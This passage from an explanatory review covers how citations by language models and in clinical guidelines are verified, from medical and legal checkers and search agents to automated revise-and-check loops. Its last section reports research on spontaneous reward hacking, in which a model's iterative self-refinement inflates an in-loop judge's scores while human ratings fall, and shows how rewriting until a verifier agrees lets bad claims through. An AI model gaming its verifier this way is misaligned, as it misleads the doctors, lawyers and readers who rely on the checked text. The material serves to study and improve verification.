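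Jin and colleagues then used Med-V1 to compare citations by GPT-4o and GPT-5 in answers to 40 medical questions. They asked for seven citation formats and looked up each reference in PubMed. When references in the five standard styles led to a real article, Med-V1 found no support for the claim in 43% to 56% of cases for GPT-4o and 45% to 53% for GPT-5. GPT-5 also made several times as many claims per answer, so a reader would see more bad citations in total. Med-V1 makes many mistakes on this kind of text and is given only titles and abstracts, so the comparison between the two models is more reliable than the rates.

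The results were worst when the models had to cite PubMed numbers directly. Every number led to a real article, so a verifier that checked only whether the number existed would have accepted them all. But Med-V1 found no support in 96% of GPT-4o's citations and 86% of GPT-5's. For example, GPT-5 cited an article on imaging in keyhole surgery for a claim about skin moisturisers.

### Flagged citations in clinical guidelines

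The same researchers ran Med-V1 on about 57,000 citations in 6,152 clinical guidelines from 2015 to 2025. It classified 54% of the cited articles as supporting the guideline's statement and 5%, about 2,700, as contradicting it. Two annotators reviewed 100 of the apparent contradictions and confirmed 32 as misattributed. The other 68 had other explanations, including poorly extracted claims, abstracts that lacked the relevant details and model errors.

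Of the 32 confirmed cases, 17 concerned whether a treatment works. One guideline said that exercise before knee replacement improved a score for physical function 12 weeks after surgery. The cited trial found no lasting benefit over those 12 weeks.

Doctors had confirmed far more of SourceCheckup's flags, agreeing with 105 (95%) of the 110 they reviewed, all on statements by GPT-4 with search that the verifier considered unsupported. The two checks used different definitions and amounts of text. Bad citations were probably also much rarer in the guidelines, which lowers the share of flags that are right even if the verifier is equally good.

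For an editor checking a guideline, finding 32 real errors in 100 flags is still worth the reading time. This figure does not show how many errors Med-V1 missed, because the annotators did not sample the citations the model judged sound or the remaining 41%, for which it found neither support nor contradiction in the abstract.

### Checking what the verifier accepts

Several other studies from 2026 compare model judges with clinicians, but mostly on whole answers. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) tests a system that writes case reports on rare diseases. The model judge and the clinicians agreed on citation accuracy in 24 of 30 assessments (weighted kappa 0.73). Each score covered a whole report, so the scores do not show whether the model judge and the clinicians objected to the same citations.

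In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), model judges and clinicians agreed much less on broader qualities. Correlations between their ratings ranged from about 0.12 for completeness to 0.39 for precision about timing, where 1 is a perfect match. Showing the model judges an audit of the citations brought their ratings closer to the clinicians' on safety and practical usefulness. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions, recommends validating a model judge against physicians separately for each criterion. By that standard, agreement on writing quality or overall accuracy is no evidence that a judge can check citations.

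Zhang and colleagues provide direct evidence on misses. They used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to verify quotations from heart and diabetes guidelines, then had two annotators label 70 of its verdicts, chosen so that 30 were of full support, 30 of partial support and 10 of neither. The annotators agreed with 91% and 89% of the verdicts, and both confirmed all 30 verdicts of full support. In every disagreement, the verifier was stricter than the annotator.

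This suggests the study understates how often the quotations were adequate. The annotators considered four or five of the 30 partial verdicts to be full support. If the same proportion held for Claude Opus 5, its share of fully supported claims would rise from 37% to about 46%.

The verifier's 30 acceptances were all correct, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. If 10% of its acceptances were wrong, a random sample of 30 would contain no errors about 4% of the time. Showing with similar confidence that fewer than 1% are wrong would take about 300 acceptances with no errors. The task was also easier than most citation checks, because the verifier only had to compare each claim with a short quotation.

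## Search agents that check legal citations

The models in Verma's pinpoint test received the page they had to judge, but a verifier checking a real brief has to find that page first, which may take several searches. A search agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a case-law database or web search, and bases each new query on earlier results. Liu and colleagues at Princeton built such an agent for legal citations and a benchmark, LePhantomCite, to test it.

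### How the agent works

The agent receives an excerpt from a brief and proceeds as follows:

1. It lists every case citation, together with any quotation or legal rule that the citation is supposed to support.
2. It keeps a written record that marks each item as pending, verified or false.
3. It chooses one action. It can look up a citation in CourtListener, search CourtListener or the web by keyword, fetch an opinion, search or read the opinion, take notes, or stop to think.
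4. It updates the record with the result and chooses again.
5. It stops when it has settled every item or has used 30 steps, and returns a list of the passages it considers false.

The researchers also tried a design without this kind of record, and it lost track of its own decisions when the search grew long.

The prompt tells the model to choose the action with the highest expected information gain, a quantity from the statistics of experimental design:

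EIG(*a*) = *H*(*θ*) − E[*H*(*θ* | *o*)]

Here *θ* stands for which citations are false, *o* is the result that action *a* might return, and *H* measures uncertainty in bits, given everything the agent has seen so far. A citation with an even chance of being false carries one bit of uncertainty. A lookup that is sure to show whether it is false gains that whole bit, and repeating it gains nothing. The model follows the instruction by picking whatever seems informative, without calculating any of these values, within a fixed order of preference: CourtListener's citation lookup first, then a keyword search there, then the web.

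### One citation through the loop

One excerpt argued that allowing an immediate appeal would not "swallow the final judgment rule" or impose significant "institutional costs". It cited *Mohawk*, 130 S. Ct. at 608-09, which means pages 608 and 609 in volume 130 of the Supreme Court Reporter. These are the main steps GPT-5 took:

| Step | Action | Result | Record afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Looks up the citation as written | Not found | No entry yet |
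| 3 | Looks up 130 S. Ct. 599, where the decision starts | *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter* | Citation and both quotations pending |
| 4 | Fetches the opinion | Full text without page numbers | Case verified, the rest pending |
| 28 | Searches the web for the two phrases and the page numbers | Documents that discuss the decision | Both quotations verified, pinpoint pending |

An agent that stopped at step 2 would have flagged a real Supreme Court decision. The lookup failed only because page 608 is in the middle of the case. The pinpoint citation was harder to verify. One document from the web search pointed to page 605 for the first phrase and page 608 for the second, but GPT-5 left the question open pending a copy of the opinion with page numbers.

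That was a sensible decision, but the agent's final answer lists only the passages it labeled false. A lawyer reading it cannot tell that the agent confirmed the quotations but never determined the page. To certify the brief, the lawyer would also need the pending items, which the agent could easily include because they are already in its record.

### How the researchers built the benchmark

LePhantomCite has 1,300 entries. For 1,000 of them, the researchers took excerpts from briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers used language models to write briefs. They assumed the original citations were sound and introduced five types of error. The table gives the number of each type in the whole benchmark.

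| Error | How the researchers made it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | Invented the name of a reporter series and added a random volume and page | 158 |
| Mismatched name and number | Substituted the name or number of another real case | 189 |
| Wrong pinpoint | Chose an earlier page of the same decision | 177 |
| Altered quotation | Had Qwen3-32B replace one or two words with synonyms | 167 |
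| Misrepresented holding | Had Qwen3-32B rewrite the legal rule so that it was wrong | 416 |

One altered excerpt is from a brief that cites *Fletcher v. District of Columbia* on when members of the US Parole Commission can be sued under a civil rights statute. The alteration changes the condition from acting under the D.C. Revitalization Act to acting under the Eighth Amendment. Other rewrites reverse the burden of proof or turn a mandatory rule into a discretionary one. A second legal expert reviewed 40 of these rewrites and agreed with 95% of the labels.

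The other 300 entries are models' own answers, some correct and some wrong. Matthew Dahl and colleagues had asked four older models to state the main holding of a case from its citation and year. They labeled the answers by whether a model's two answers agreed, so a model that repeated the same mistake would have counted as correct. Liu and colleagues took one answer for each of 300 cases and checked them all in Westlaw.

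The first type of error is easier to detect than most fabrications in real filings, because the reporter series it cites doesn't exist and a lawyer might notice that without looking anything up. The false *Zicherman* citation in *Mata* is closer to the second type.

### What the agents caught

The researchers tested the agents on 390 of the entries. GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors, and its F1 score of 55.0% implies that 40.8% of its flags were right. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Opus 4.8 and access to the web and CourtListener. It caught 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags were right. For every 100 errors in the entries, GPT-5 would therefore raise about 120 false flags and Claude Code about 20.

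Errors are much rarer in a real brief, so a smaller share of flags would be correct for both. The catch rates are also slightly inflated, because the agents did not have to name the type of error and flagging the right passage for the wrong reason counted as a catch.

The table shows the catch rates by type, in percent, for four of the six systems.

| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
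|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | 100.0 | 93.5 | 100.0 | 58.1 |
| Mismatched name and number | 100.0 | 83.8 | 100.0 | 49.1 |
| Wrong pinpoint | 52.8 | 3.6 | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| Altered quotation | 95.2 | 71.7 | 78.6 | 31.0 |
| Misrepresented holding | 83.2 | 66.4 | 60.3 | 45.8 |

The stronger agents used a larger share of their actions to search the text of opinions they had fetched. This share was 37% for GPT-5 and 15% for Qwen3-8B, which used nearly half of its actions to look up citations.

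The paper's main table gives different figures for GPT-5, apparently from another run: a catch rate of 82.8%, with 47.6% of its flags right. In the same table, GPT-5 without search caught 63.1% of the errors with about the same share of right flags, so searching added roughly 20 points to its catch rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash also caught more with search (65.3%, up from 45.5%), but it raised so many more false flags that its F1 score fell. *LegalCiteBench* (2026), which tests models on American case citations without any outside source, likewise found that they struggle to recall the exact citations.

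### Why pinpoints came out lowest

In tests by Liu and colleagues, five of the six systems, including GPT-5, detected wrong pinpoints less often than any other type of error. GPT-5 caught only 52.8% of them, compared with 83.2% of misrepresented holdings. The sixth system, Qwen3.6-27B, was about equally poor at detecting both. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that misrepresented content is the hardest type of error for every system to detect.

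The researchers blame the databases for the poor results on pinpoint citations. Official page numbers come from commercial publishers, and free copies of opinions often lack them. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a blog post by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, reports an earlier catch rate of only 18.2% for GPT-5 and attributes it to missing information rather than the model's ability.

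The later figure of 52.8% partly supports them. The prompt in the current version of the paper explains how to read page markers in the text of an opinion and tells the agent not to report a pinpoint error if the text has no markers. If the agent didn't have these markers in the earlier run, adding them would explain most of the improvement. Claude Code used a different connection to CourtListener and a different prompt, so it may not have had the markers, which would make its 3.6% a poor measure of its ability.

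Page numbers alone would probably not solve the problem. In Verma's test, models given the cited page still accepted many wrong pinpoint citations. It is unclear how many of GPT-5's remaining misses came from opinions without page numbers.

### Step limits and repeated searches

The researchers examined GPT-5's misses on the three types of error that are easiest to settle: nonexistent cases, mismatched names and altered quotations. A quarter of these misses occurred because the agent reached the 30-step limit before checking everything. Another 21% were reliability failures, in which the agent stopped early with citations still unchecked, overlooked a quotation or rule attached to a citation, or returned its answer in the wrong format.

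GPT-5 reached the step limit on 37% of the excerpts, although half of the excerpts contained no more than two citations. It wasted many steps on redundant searches. In about half of the excerpts, it repeated a search that had already run successfully, or ran a near-copy of one, despite the instruction to choose the most informative action. Usually the earlier search had found nothing, and the agent tried again when it could have concluded that the citation was false.

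Repeated searching can also undo a correct verdict. Sometimes GPT-5 found a quotation, searched for it again in slightly different words, failed to find it, and became less confident in the first result. Claude Code repeated itself less, and 7.4% of its calls were exact duplicates. But 21.5% of its calls to CourtListener were invalid because it guessed tool names instead of looking up which tools it had.

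A higher limit would probably catch more errors, but whole briefs would make these problems worse. GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps on an excerpt, and the longest brief the researchers collected has 193 pages and more than 1,000 citations. Splitting a brief into excerpts would keep each search short, but it would also separate some short citations, such as *Mohawk* above, from their full references earlier in the brief.

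### Cases that free databases do not have

CourtListener returned nothing for about 10% of the citations in the collected briefs. Most of these citations used a Westlaw or Lexis number, which those companies assign to decisions in their own databases. The researchers left all of them unaltered, so any agent that flagged one raised a false alarm. On the 132 of these citations in the test set, the false-alarm rate was 65.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 25.0% for GPT-5. Claude Code's rate was 10.9% on a slightly smaller set.

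The difference comes from what an agent does after the first lookup fails. One excerpt cited *Walters v. Benedict College*, a 2006 decision by a trial court in South Carolina, as 2006 WL 644442. A lookup of that number on CourtListener failed. GPT-5 then searched the web, found a document from a federal court in Pennsylvania that cited *Walters* with the same number, and linked the case to a docket on CourtListener. A later search of Google Scholar found nothing, but GPT-5 reasoned that Scholar often lacks unpublished decisions and marked the citation as verified. These searches established that the case exists but did not give the agent the opinion to read, so any claim about what the court held would have remained unchecked.

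GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 citations through other sources and left 33 pending. Claude Code tended to search for the content of the cited decision and often found the case under another identifier, but it did not check the cited Westlaw or Lexis number.

This leniency helps an agent more on the benchmark than it would in checking a real brief. Since the researchers altered only citations that CourtListener could find, the test contains no real case with a false Westlaw number and no invented case with a plausible one. An agent that accepted every Westlaw number without checking it would get a perfect score on these citations. The low false-alarm rates therefore show that an agent can avoid treating a citation's absence from the database as proof of fabrication, but not that it can detect fabricated citations among those the database lacks.

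Access to the commercial databases would help with both, but it is expensive. Liu and colleagues report charges of up to $100 for a single query, and PACER, the federal courts' system, charges by the page. CourtListener also does not show whether a decision is still good law, so an agent that relies on it cannot check that. People who represent themselves in court are the most likely to depend on free tools, and, according to the researchers, they account for a growing share of filings with false citations.

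Canada has a free legal database, CanLII, which is run by a non-profit organisation. It covers courts in every part of the country and is generally complete for decisions after 2001. Ontario's human rights tribunal has said that anyone can check whether a case exists with "a simple search on CanLII". But CanLII does not allow automated agents, as Liu and colleagues note in their blog post, so a search agent could not use it to check citations.

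### Mistakes in the original briefs

Some of GPT-5's apparent false alarms had correctly flagged mistakes by the lawyers who wrote the briefs. The researchers list 17 of these mistakes, most of them slips in names and numbers. One brief cited *Vela v. City of Houston* at 216 F.3d 659, which should be 276 F.3d 659. Another quoted the phrase "jurisdiction over all" where the court had written "jurisdiction of all".

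One of the 17 is doubtful. The brief has "so theoretical and broad" where the decision has "so abstract and sweeping". The researchers made their artificial misquotations by swapping two words for synonyms, so this may be one of their alterations.

The researchers added these errors to the labels and stopped counting flags on about 20 debatable passages as false alarms. This is fair to GPT-5, but they found the missing errors by reviewing GPT-5's flags, so real errors that only another model flagged would still count as false alarms.

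### Checking one claim against a whole opinion

After an agent finds an opinion, it must still exercise judgement, which another benchmark, PARCEL, tests. Demir and Canbaz (2026) presented the dataset in *When Citations Mislead?* at ICAIL, a conference on artificial intelligence and law. It uses explanatory parentheticals, the short notes that lawyers put after a citation to say what the case decided, such as "(holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense)".

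The researchers took 85 decisions from 2024 and 2025 by New York's highest court and had a language model write up to ten accurate notes for each. The model then distorted these notes in seven ways. Four of the distortions contradict the decision, for example by reversing the outcome or attributing a dissenting judge's view to the majority. The other three add something the decision does not contain, such as a precedent it never cites. This gave 3,396 claims, a quarter accurate, half contradicted by the decision and a quarter absent from it. Seven models read each claim with the full decision and labelled the claim supported, refuted or not found.

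| Model | Contradicted claims accepted | Absent claims accepted | Accurate claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.4% | 3.7% | 0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 1.2% | 9.6% | 1% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 2.4% | 8.3% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.0% | 12.6% | 1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 13.4% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.1% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4% | 48.8% | 11% |

The first two columns show misses, and the last shows the rounded false-alarm rate. Most of these results are very good, and far better than Gemini 1.5 Pro's on whole medical articles. But the medical articles contained their authors' own errors, whereas here a language model planted errors on instruction. Demir and Canbaz name only one model, Gemini 3 Flash, in describing how they built the dataset, and it also did best. If it wrote the distortions, it may have had an advantage in recognising them.

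Every model accepted absent claims more often than contradicted ones. A contradicted claim conflicts with a particular sentence in the decision, whereas no sentence shows that a claim is absent. The hardest claims involved a precedent that the decision never cites. The models labelled these correctly 72% of the time on average, and Llama did so only 24% of the time. An agent that could search the opinion for the precedent's name would catch most of them with one search. Among contradicted claims, the models did worst on those that confused the majority with the dissent, but they still averaged 86%.

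Some of the remaining mistakes are debatable. In one decision, the court upheld a conviction under section 600(2)(a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law. The claim described the case as an appeal from a conviction for leaving the scene of a personal injury accident, and at least six of the seven models accepted it. Demir and Canbaz count this as an error because the decision gives only the section number, so the models must have supplied its meaning from memory. They are right that a verifier should not rely on memory, because it could misremember another statute. But the claim is accurate, and a lawyer who looked up the section would accept it too.

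### Commercial checkers

Lawyers can already buy tools that do some of this work. *Fighting Hallucinations*, Black's overview for the *ABA Journal*, describes seven. Some only check whether the cited cases exist. LawDroid CiteCheck AI, for example, extracts the citations from a document, looks them up in public databases such as CourtListener, and marks them valid or invalid. BriefCatch RealityCheck adds a language model that looks for misquotations and misstated holdings. Black advises firms to ask how accurate a tool is and which case-law databases it uses, but gives no accuracy figures for any of the seven.

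No systematic independent test of these checkers appears to exist. The closest is a journalist's trial, reported in LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025). He gave the tool the citations from *Mata*, and it identified all the invented cases in about 50 seconds. He then added a couple of fake citations to an appeal brief he had once filed, and the tool flagged those too. All of these errors were fabrications, a type that GPT-5 and Gemini also caught every time in LePhantomCite. The trial included no wrong pinpoints or misrepresented holdings, which this kind of lookup could not detect.

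The lack of testing matters more for products that lawyers use to certify a brief. LawNext's *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025) describes a report meant to reassure law firm partners before they sign. It gives them an audit trail showing that the software has checked every citation to cases and evidence. The audit trail's value depends on how many bad citations the check misses, and that figure is not public.

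Researchers have tested a related type of product, research assistants that answer legal questions from a commercial database. Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free*, found that Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% of their questions accurately and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other legal tools they tried. They tested 2024 versions, and Berman (2026), in *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?*, warns against applying the results to current ones. But he also reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's newer assistant, CoCounsel. These products write answers and drafts, so their errors don't show how well a checker built on the same database would work, but they do suggest that a complete database is not enough to prevent errors.

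## Revising the text after the check

The search agents that Liu and colleagues tested only list the citations they consider false, and a person decides what to do about them. Other systems edit the text themselves, which saves work but makes a verifier's mistakes more harmful. An automatic revision based on a false alarm can turn a true sentence into a false one, rather than just wasting a few minutes of a person's time.

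### The loop and its four repairs

Most of these systems follow some version of this procedure:

1. Split the text into claims and find a passage for each.
2. Have the verifier judge whether the passage supports the claim.
3. Leave the claims that pass. Repair each failed claim by deleting it, weakening it, correcting it to match the source, or attaching a different source.
4. Check the repaired claims again.
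5. Stop when every claim passes or after a fixed number of rounds, and merge the claims into a continuous text.

An invented example is the claim "In adults over 75 with atrial fibrillation, 5 mg of drug A twice daily reduced strokes by a third [1]". In source 1, only younger patients received 5 mg, and older ones received 2.5 mg.

| Repair | Revised claim | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | None | The answer no longer gives a dose. |
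| Weaken | Drug A can reduce strokes [1]. | The claim is true but no help in prescribing. |
| Correct | In adults over 75, 2.5 mg twice daily reduced strokes by a third [1]. | If the search found only the passage on younger patients, the system may change the age instead of the dose. |
| Re-source | The original claim, now citing [6] | Source 6 may mention 5 mg only in passing, and the wrong dose stays. |

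All four revisions could pass the next check, because the verifier only compares a claim with a source. Only the correction gives the doctor the right dose. In a legal brief, weakening "must" to "may" can make a citation accurate but remove the point of the argument.

Some repairs are safe enough to automate. *citecheck: An MCP Server for Automated Bibliographic Verification and Repair* (2026) describes a tool that checks reference lists and separates replacements it can safely make from findings that a person has to review. The same division makes sense for claims. A program can fix the year in a reference without review, but a doctor should check any change to a dose.

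### RARR

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) made the research-and-revise approach well known. It describes a system that finds sources for a finished text and edits whatever those sources contradict. PaLM, a Google language model, writes questions about the text. Google Search returns five pages for each question, and a ranking model keeps the best four-sentence passage. PaLM then works out how the text and the passage would each answer the question, and edits the text only if the answers differ. The system rejects edits above a fixed size.

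The researchers scored attribution, the share of sentences that the evidence fully supports, and also preservation:

*P* = *I* × max(1 − *L*/*n*, 0)

*I* is 1 if human judges think the revision completely keeps the original's intent and 0 if they don't, *L* is the number of single-character changes, and *n* is the length of the original. Without the second score, a system could get perfect attribution by replacing the text with a copy of a source.

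On PaLM's answers to factual questions, RARR raised the share of fully supported sentences from 35.4% to 43.4% and kept the intent of 90% of the texts. An older editor, EFEC, reached 48.3% but kept the intent of only 16%, often because it cut a passage to one sentence. The gain is credible because the scores came from human judges who took no part in the revision. However, more than half of the sentences still lacked full support, and RARR tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence.

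Some of RARR's edits also introduced errors. One text correctly stated that the series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC. The search returned a page from MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, and RARR changed NBC to MeTV. In another text, it corrected the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand from five to four but left the conclusion that he can count to five on one hand. A medical system could similarly correct a dose but leave the old number of tablets in the next sentence, so the second check has to cover more than the repaired claim.

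### VeriCite

RARR edits claims, whereas the system that Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCite*, describe deletes them. It works in three stages:

1. The generator answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them. T5 TRUE, the entailment model, checks each statement against its citations, and the program discards the statements that fail.
2. The generator writes a separate answer from each passage it considers useful. T5 TRUE checks these statements too, and each one that passes gets a citation to the passage it came from.
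3. The generator merges the surviving statements, removes repetition and combines citations, with instructions not to change the meaning.

In the second stage, the system has the passage before it writes the statement, so it never has to look for a source to fit a finished sentence. But nothing checks the merged text, so a mistake in the third stage would go unnoticed.

Qian and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on four sets of general-knowledge questions. The average citation F1 score, which combines citation recall and precision, was 6 to 12 points higher than with ordinary prompting, while average correctness changed by less than a point. On open-ended questions from Reddit, however, deletion left all five models' answers with a smaller share of the expected claims. With Llama-3-8B, that share fell from 12.8% to 10.6%, while citation F1 rose from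 38 to 59.

The check improved the citations much more than the answers. In one test, removing T5 TRUE from the system lowered citation F1 from 77.7 to 68.9 but left correctness at 41.6. The researchers also tried other verifiers on 200 questions. Citation F1 was 73.0 when Llama-3-8B checked its own statements, compared with 80.1 for T5 TRUE and 79.2 for DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Llama may have done worst because it was checking its own work or because it is a weak verifier.

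Qian and colleagues do not name the model that calculated these scores. The metrics come from a 2023 benchmark whose automatic scoring uses T5 TRUE. If they used the same scoring, T5 TRUE both decided which statements to keep and graded the result, and both comparisons favour T5 TRUE.

### The Munich study

Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, tested a system at the Technical University of Munich in which GPT-4o wrote, checked and revised medical answers. GPT-4o answered each question from seven passages of clinical guidelines and split the answer into atomic facts, typically seven. The system then retrieved seven new passages for each fact, and GPT-4o judged the fact true or false. It rewrote the false facts and checked them again, for up to three rounds, then worked the corrections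 into the answer. The process used about ten times as many tokens as answering alone.

The verifier compared facts with a library of guidelines and not with a particular citation, so the catch rates below are for wrong statements.

| Question set | Questions | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer (validation) | 50 | 78% | 4% | 20% | 8% |
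| Prostate and breast cancer (test) | 60 | 47% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Real tumour-board cases | 40 | 46% | 1% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology | 65 | 52% | 0% | 7.7% | 3% |

The researchers refined their prompts on the validation set, where adding worked examples raised the catch rate from 44% to 78%. The catch rate of 46% to 52% on the other sets is a better guide to performance on new questions.

A tumour board is a meeting at which specialists agree on a patient's treatment, and these cases were the hardest. The published percentages are consistent with GPT-4o catching about 34 wrong facts, missing 40 and raising six false alarms. Half of the answers improved, but roughly one undetected wrong fact remained per answer. One of the six false alarms apparently led GPT-4o to replace a true fact with a false one. Vladika and colleagues chose three rounds because that was enough to correct every unsupported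 fact, but this can only mean every fact GPT-4o had flagged, since the facts it missed were never sent for correction.

The abstract gives an "80% hallucination detection rate", which GPT-4o did not reach on any of the four sets. It detected 50% of hallucinations on the validation set, 38% on the test set, 25% on the tumour-board cases and 0% in neurology. The only matching result comes from a separate comparison of models on the validation set, in which MedGemma 27B, an open-weight medical model from Google, detected 80%. The abstract also reports improvement in up to 50% of answers, which is GPT-4o's result on the tumour-board cases. All of these detection rates are based on very few errors, because the researchers classified at most 3% of either model's facts as hallucinations. The 38% is consistent with three detected out of eight, and the 0% is based on at most two hallucinations.

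The comparison of models also shows that a false alarm can damage a text. When MedGemma wrongly flagged a true fact, its rewrite made the fact false 44% of the time. OpenBioLLM 70B, another medical model, improved 4% of its answers and made 10% worse.

### Who scored the Munich answers

The size of the improvement varied with who judged it. One medically trained author rated the validation and tumour-board answers, supervised by the colleague who had written the prompts. Four "blinded" doctors rated the test set and found six of 60 answers better and none worse. "Blinded" presumably means that they didn't know each other's verdicts or which system they were judging. The tumour-board cases left more room for improvement because the guidelines contained no ready-made answer, so the choice of raters may not explain the difference. But no independent rater confirmed the largest gain in the study.

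Two language models also scored the revisions. One of them, GPT-4.1, which had taken no part in the loop, graded GPT-4o's validation answers on seven criteria before and after revision. Correctness stayed at 66, completeness fell from 93 to 92, and no criterion improved. The human rater had judged a fifth of the same answers better after revision. Averaging the scores over 50 answers may hide a few corrected facts, or the human may have been generous.

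GPT-4o graded the answers on AMEGA, a benchmark of 135 questions on following medical guidelines. The score for its own answers rose from 25.4 to 26.5 with the fact-checking loop and to 28.3 with self-refine, a simpler method in which a model criticises its whole answer and rewrites it. GPT-4o therefore made its largest gain when it wrote, criticised and graded the same answers. It may have favoured answers that matched its own preferences, or the freer rewrite may have added content that earns marks on the benchmark.

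Another reason to doubt that these scores measure medical quality is that, before any revision, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 16.0, while Llama 3.2 3B, a far smaller and older model, scored 20.2. The researchers suggest that their prompts suited GPT models better than Gemini.

### Finding a source for a finished sentence

When a citation fails, the easiest repair is to keep the sentence and look for another source, but this search can favour sources that agree with the sentence. Gao, Dai and colleagues give the example of a text which claimed that California produces the most peaches. When they used that sentence as the query, they found an article that made the same claim. RARR searched with the question "Which state produces the most peaches?" and found a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California. A system that replaces sources should therefore search with a neutral question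 and be able to reject the sentence as wrong.

A model can also mistake a source that resembles a sentence for one that supports it. This was the most common reason for a wrong citation in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024), which tested Gemini and a pairing of GPT-4 with Vertex on adding citations to finished sentences. Vertex is a Google tool that scores how well each source supports a text. In the Munich study, GPT-4o had to link each fact in the test set to the guideline passage behind it, and its first choice was correct 75% of the time.

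Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how little a passage has to resemble a sentence for a model to cite it. They built on *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024), which uses the term post-rationalization for when a model settles on an answer first and then looks for documents to support it. Khan and Bhuyan had Qwen2.5-7B answer questions from five passages, with one citation per sentence. They then copied four words from a sentence in its answer into a passage that sentence had not cited, and ran the model again.

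In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead, although the better article was still available. Overall, the model switched its citation to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of its sentences on three sets of Wikipedia questions and for 3% on a set of web questions. Other groups had trained three search agents from the same model by rewarding correct answers, and these agents switched at broadly similar rates.

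### Repairs that only make a source exist

Some repair pipelines check that a new source exists but not that it supports the claim. *Citation Hallucination Determines Success* (Shi et al.) compared six AI systems that write medical research papers, using three epidemiology tasks. Each system hallucinated between 2.9% and 36.8% of its references. Adding a multi-agent pipeline that verified and repaired references raised the best system's citation score from 40.0 to 90.9 and its total score from 68.9 to 81.8.

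A program assigned the citation score. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, objects that the study shows only that the replacement references exist in Crossref or PubMed, not that they are relevant to the claims. A real article about the wrong patients would therefore count as a successful repair, as would most of the irrelevant PubMed IDs that GPT-4o cited in the Med-V1 study.

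A single model judge gave the repaired system 55.5, the lowest score, while the combined scoring method ranked it first. Shi et al. take this as evidence against relying on one model's opinion. It could equally be evidence against the combined method, because the pipeline had repaired the references to meet that method's scoring standard.

Web links have the same problem. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, gave three models a tool that tests whether a link works and whether the Internet Archive has ever stored the page. The models could call it repeatedly while answering 435 questions. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same tool produced the scores before and after, which matters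 less when testing whether a page exists than when judging whether it supports a claim. The tool does not read the pages, so these results do not show whether the working links support the claims they are cited for.

The generator also has to act on the results. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had flagged, some for up to 14 rounds. This is one reason to limit the number of rounds and to report what still fails at the end.

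### Rewriting until the verifier agrees

Each new round also gives the verifier another chance to accept a bad claim. Suppose a text contains 1,000 bad claims, and the verifier catches 80% of the bad claims it sees. Each rewrite fixes half of the claims it is applied to, and the verifier accepts every fixed claim. For simplicity, assume the verifier still catches 80% of the claims that remain bad after each rewrite.

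| Step | Bad claims at the start | Fixed and accepted | Still bad but accepted | Still flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 1,000 | 0 | 200 | 800 |
| First rewrite | 800 | 400 | 80 | 320 |
| Second rewrite | 320 | 160 | 32 | 128 |
| Third rewrite | 128 | 64 | 13 | 51 |

The verifier has accepted 949 of the 1,000 claims, but 325 of those are still bad. It missed 200 of them at the first check and accepted another 125 after a rewrite. Running it again on the finished text would reveal almost nothing if it repeats its verdicts, because the loop has already removed or rewritten the claims it flagged. A different verifier that also catches 80% of bad claims, and whose errors are unrelated to the first one's, would flag 260 of the 325.

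A real generator can make this worse by learning from the verifier's objections. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had GPT-3.5 edit 23 college application essays over five rounds, while a second copy of GPT-3.5 gave scores and advice. Human raters scored the essays separately, using the same criteria. The second copy scored the edited essays much higher than the human raters did, and in the last round the human scores fell while the model's stayed high.

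The researchers also had GPT-3.5 score each essay outside the loop, without the earlier versions or the advice. Those scores stayed close to the human ones. The judge in the loop diverged from the human raters when author and judge were given the same history, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when they were given different amounts of it. GPT-4 inflated its scores less than GPT-3.5 did.

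Essay quality is more subjective than whether a passage supports a claim, and both models are old, so the effect may be larger or smaller for citations. Still, the result suggests that a final verifier should see only the finished text and its sources, without the earlier drafts, objections or explanations. Otherwise, the generator's account of how it fixed a citation could influence the verdict.

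A fresh copy of the same model is probably not enough for the final check. It may be less influenced by the revision history, but it has no obvious reason to reject any of the 200 claims that the first copy accepted immediately, so catching errors among them requires a different model or a person. The final check also has to cover every claim in the text, including those that passed the first time, because merging and editing can introduce new errors.

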